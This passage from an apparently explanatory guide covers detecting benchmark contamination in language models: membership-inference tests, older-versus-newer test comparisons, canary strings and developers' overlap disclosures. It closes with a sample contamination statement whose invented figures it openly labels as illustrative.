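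Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions: that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on, that it has memorised parts of that text, and that its predictions of how the text continues are more certain. From each of several collections, they took up to 1,000 texts the model had been trained on and up to 1,000 it had not. They used the AUC to measure how well each method distinguished the two groups.

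On pretraining data, the methods performed about as well as guessing. Their average AUC for Pythia and OLMo 2 ranged from 0.49 in the worst domain to 0.53 in the best. Results on fine-tuning data varied widely. For a medical model, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, and one method reached 0.994 on one dataset.

This doesn't help a researcher who fine-tunes a public model, because they already know the fine-tuning data and need to find out what was in the pretraining data. The methods might still detect test items that the base model's developers used in a late training stage.

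A method can also look better than it is. When Fu and colleagues drew the seen and unseen texts from different domains, the AUC depended mainly on which domain had more predictable text. A researcher who compares old benchmark items with new ones could likewise mistake a change of subject for evidence of memorisation.

Combining their results with earlier work, Fu and colleagues conclude that six of the eight assumptions can fail. The other two, which concern recalling hidden key details and losing accuracy on altered items, remain untested because they depend on very specific conditions. A model can learn the general patterns of a benchmark without memorising any item, so undetected exposure can still have an effect. Long verbatim reproduction, as in OpenAI's examples, is still persuasive evidence of exposure, but its absence is only weak evidence that a model wasn't exposed.

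Another check is to compare a model's results on older and newer test material. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones, according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. The newer problems could have been harder, but they would have to be much harder to explain the result. The relevant date is when the material became public, which may be well before the benchmark's release. For example, the fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

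Some benchmark builders put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the string, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on the files. Neither method works for copies without the string or for the websites and books the builders took the items from.

### What developers disclose

All these methods substitute for information that the base model's developers have. Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports scores on public test sets should publish either the training data or an overlap figure for each test set, along with a clear description of how it was calculated.

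Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found that nine met this standard. Four had open training data, and five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had published an analysis. Three of the nine met it only after the researchers contacted the developers. The researchers did not assess the quality of the analyses.

The figures are hard to compare because developers use different methods. Zhang and colleagues tried to get them to adopt a common protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the effort stalled because developers had little incentive to take part. A single percentage can also combine very different kinds of matches. In a search of the Pile, some matches were leaked questions, while others were quotations from news stories or stock exam phrases such as "Which one of the following could be".

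Later disclosure has been uneven. The K2-Horizon developers published match rates, and the Olmo 3 team released its training corpus. Ganhotra quotes much shorter notices from OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Neither quoted notice gives the overlap figures that Zhang and colleagues want.

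Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with an audit trail. It would list the checks for leakage, the results of manual review, any requirements that appear in the tests but not in the task descriptions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Companies would have to do the same for their private benchmarks. Private test items are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check them.

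### A model statement for a multi-dataset paper

Researchers who fine-tune someone else's model can report what they checked themselves, even though they can't supply the model's missing overlap figures. The statement below does this for the worked example, with invented figures where the example has none.

> Our score estimates accuracy on new posts by new authors on T's forum. We fine-tuned one model for T, using the benchmark's own training split (5,000 posts) and corpora A, B, C and D (10,000 posts each). The appendix lists their versions, file hashes and known parent datasets. We compared every training post with every post in T, ignoring labels, capitals and punctuation, and counted two posts as copies if the Jaccard similarity of their word pairs was at least 0.6. We also read the 20 training posts closest to each test post by embedding. The first search found 188 copies in A and 200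 in C, and the second found 12 more in A. We found none in B, D or the training split. The datasets' owners hashed author names with a common key, and we removed all posts by T's authors, including every copy. This removed 600 posts from A, 3,000 from B and 600 from C; D and the training split had none. We trained on the remaining 40,800 posts, in which both searches found no further copies. We kept other posts from T's forum because our claim is limited to that forum. Our base model dates from March 2025, and its developers have published neither its training data nor any overlap figures for T. T's posts have been public since 2022 and its labels since 2023. When given the first half of each post, the base model reproduced the second half for 9 of T's 1,000 posts and for 1 of 1,000 posts written after its release. It has therefore probably trained on some of T's posts. Accuracy was 80.0%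 on all of T and 79.9% without those nine posts. We do not know how many other posts the base model saw, whether it saw their labels, whether any author used a second account, or whether our searches missed paraphrases.

The two accuracies in the last paragraph are not an estimate of inflation, because the nine posts are only those the model could recite. To learn more, the team could use T's guideline to label some of the posts written after the base model's release, and test on those as well. It could also repeat the fine-tuning with a base model whose training data is public, and compare the two models on the posts that only one of them had seen.
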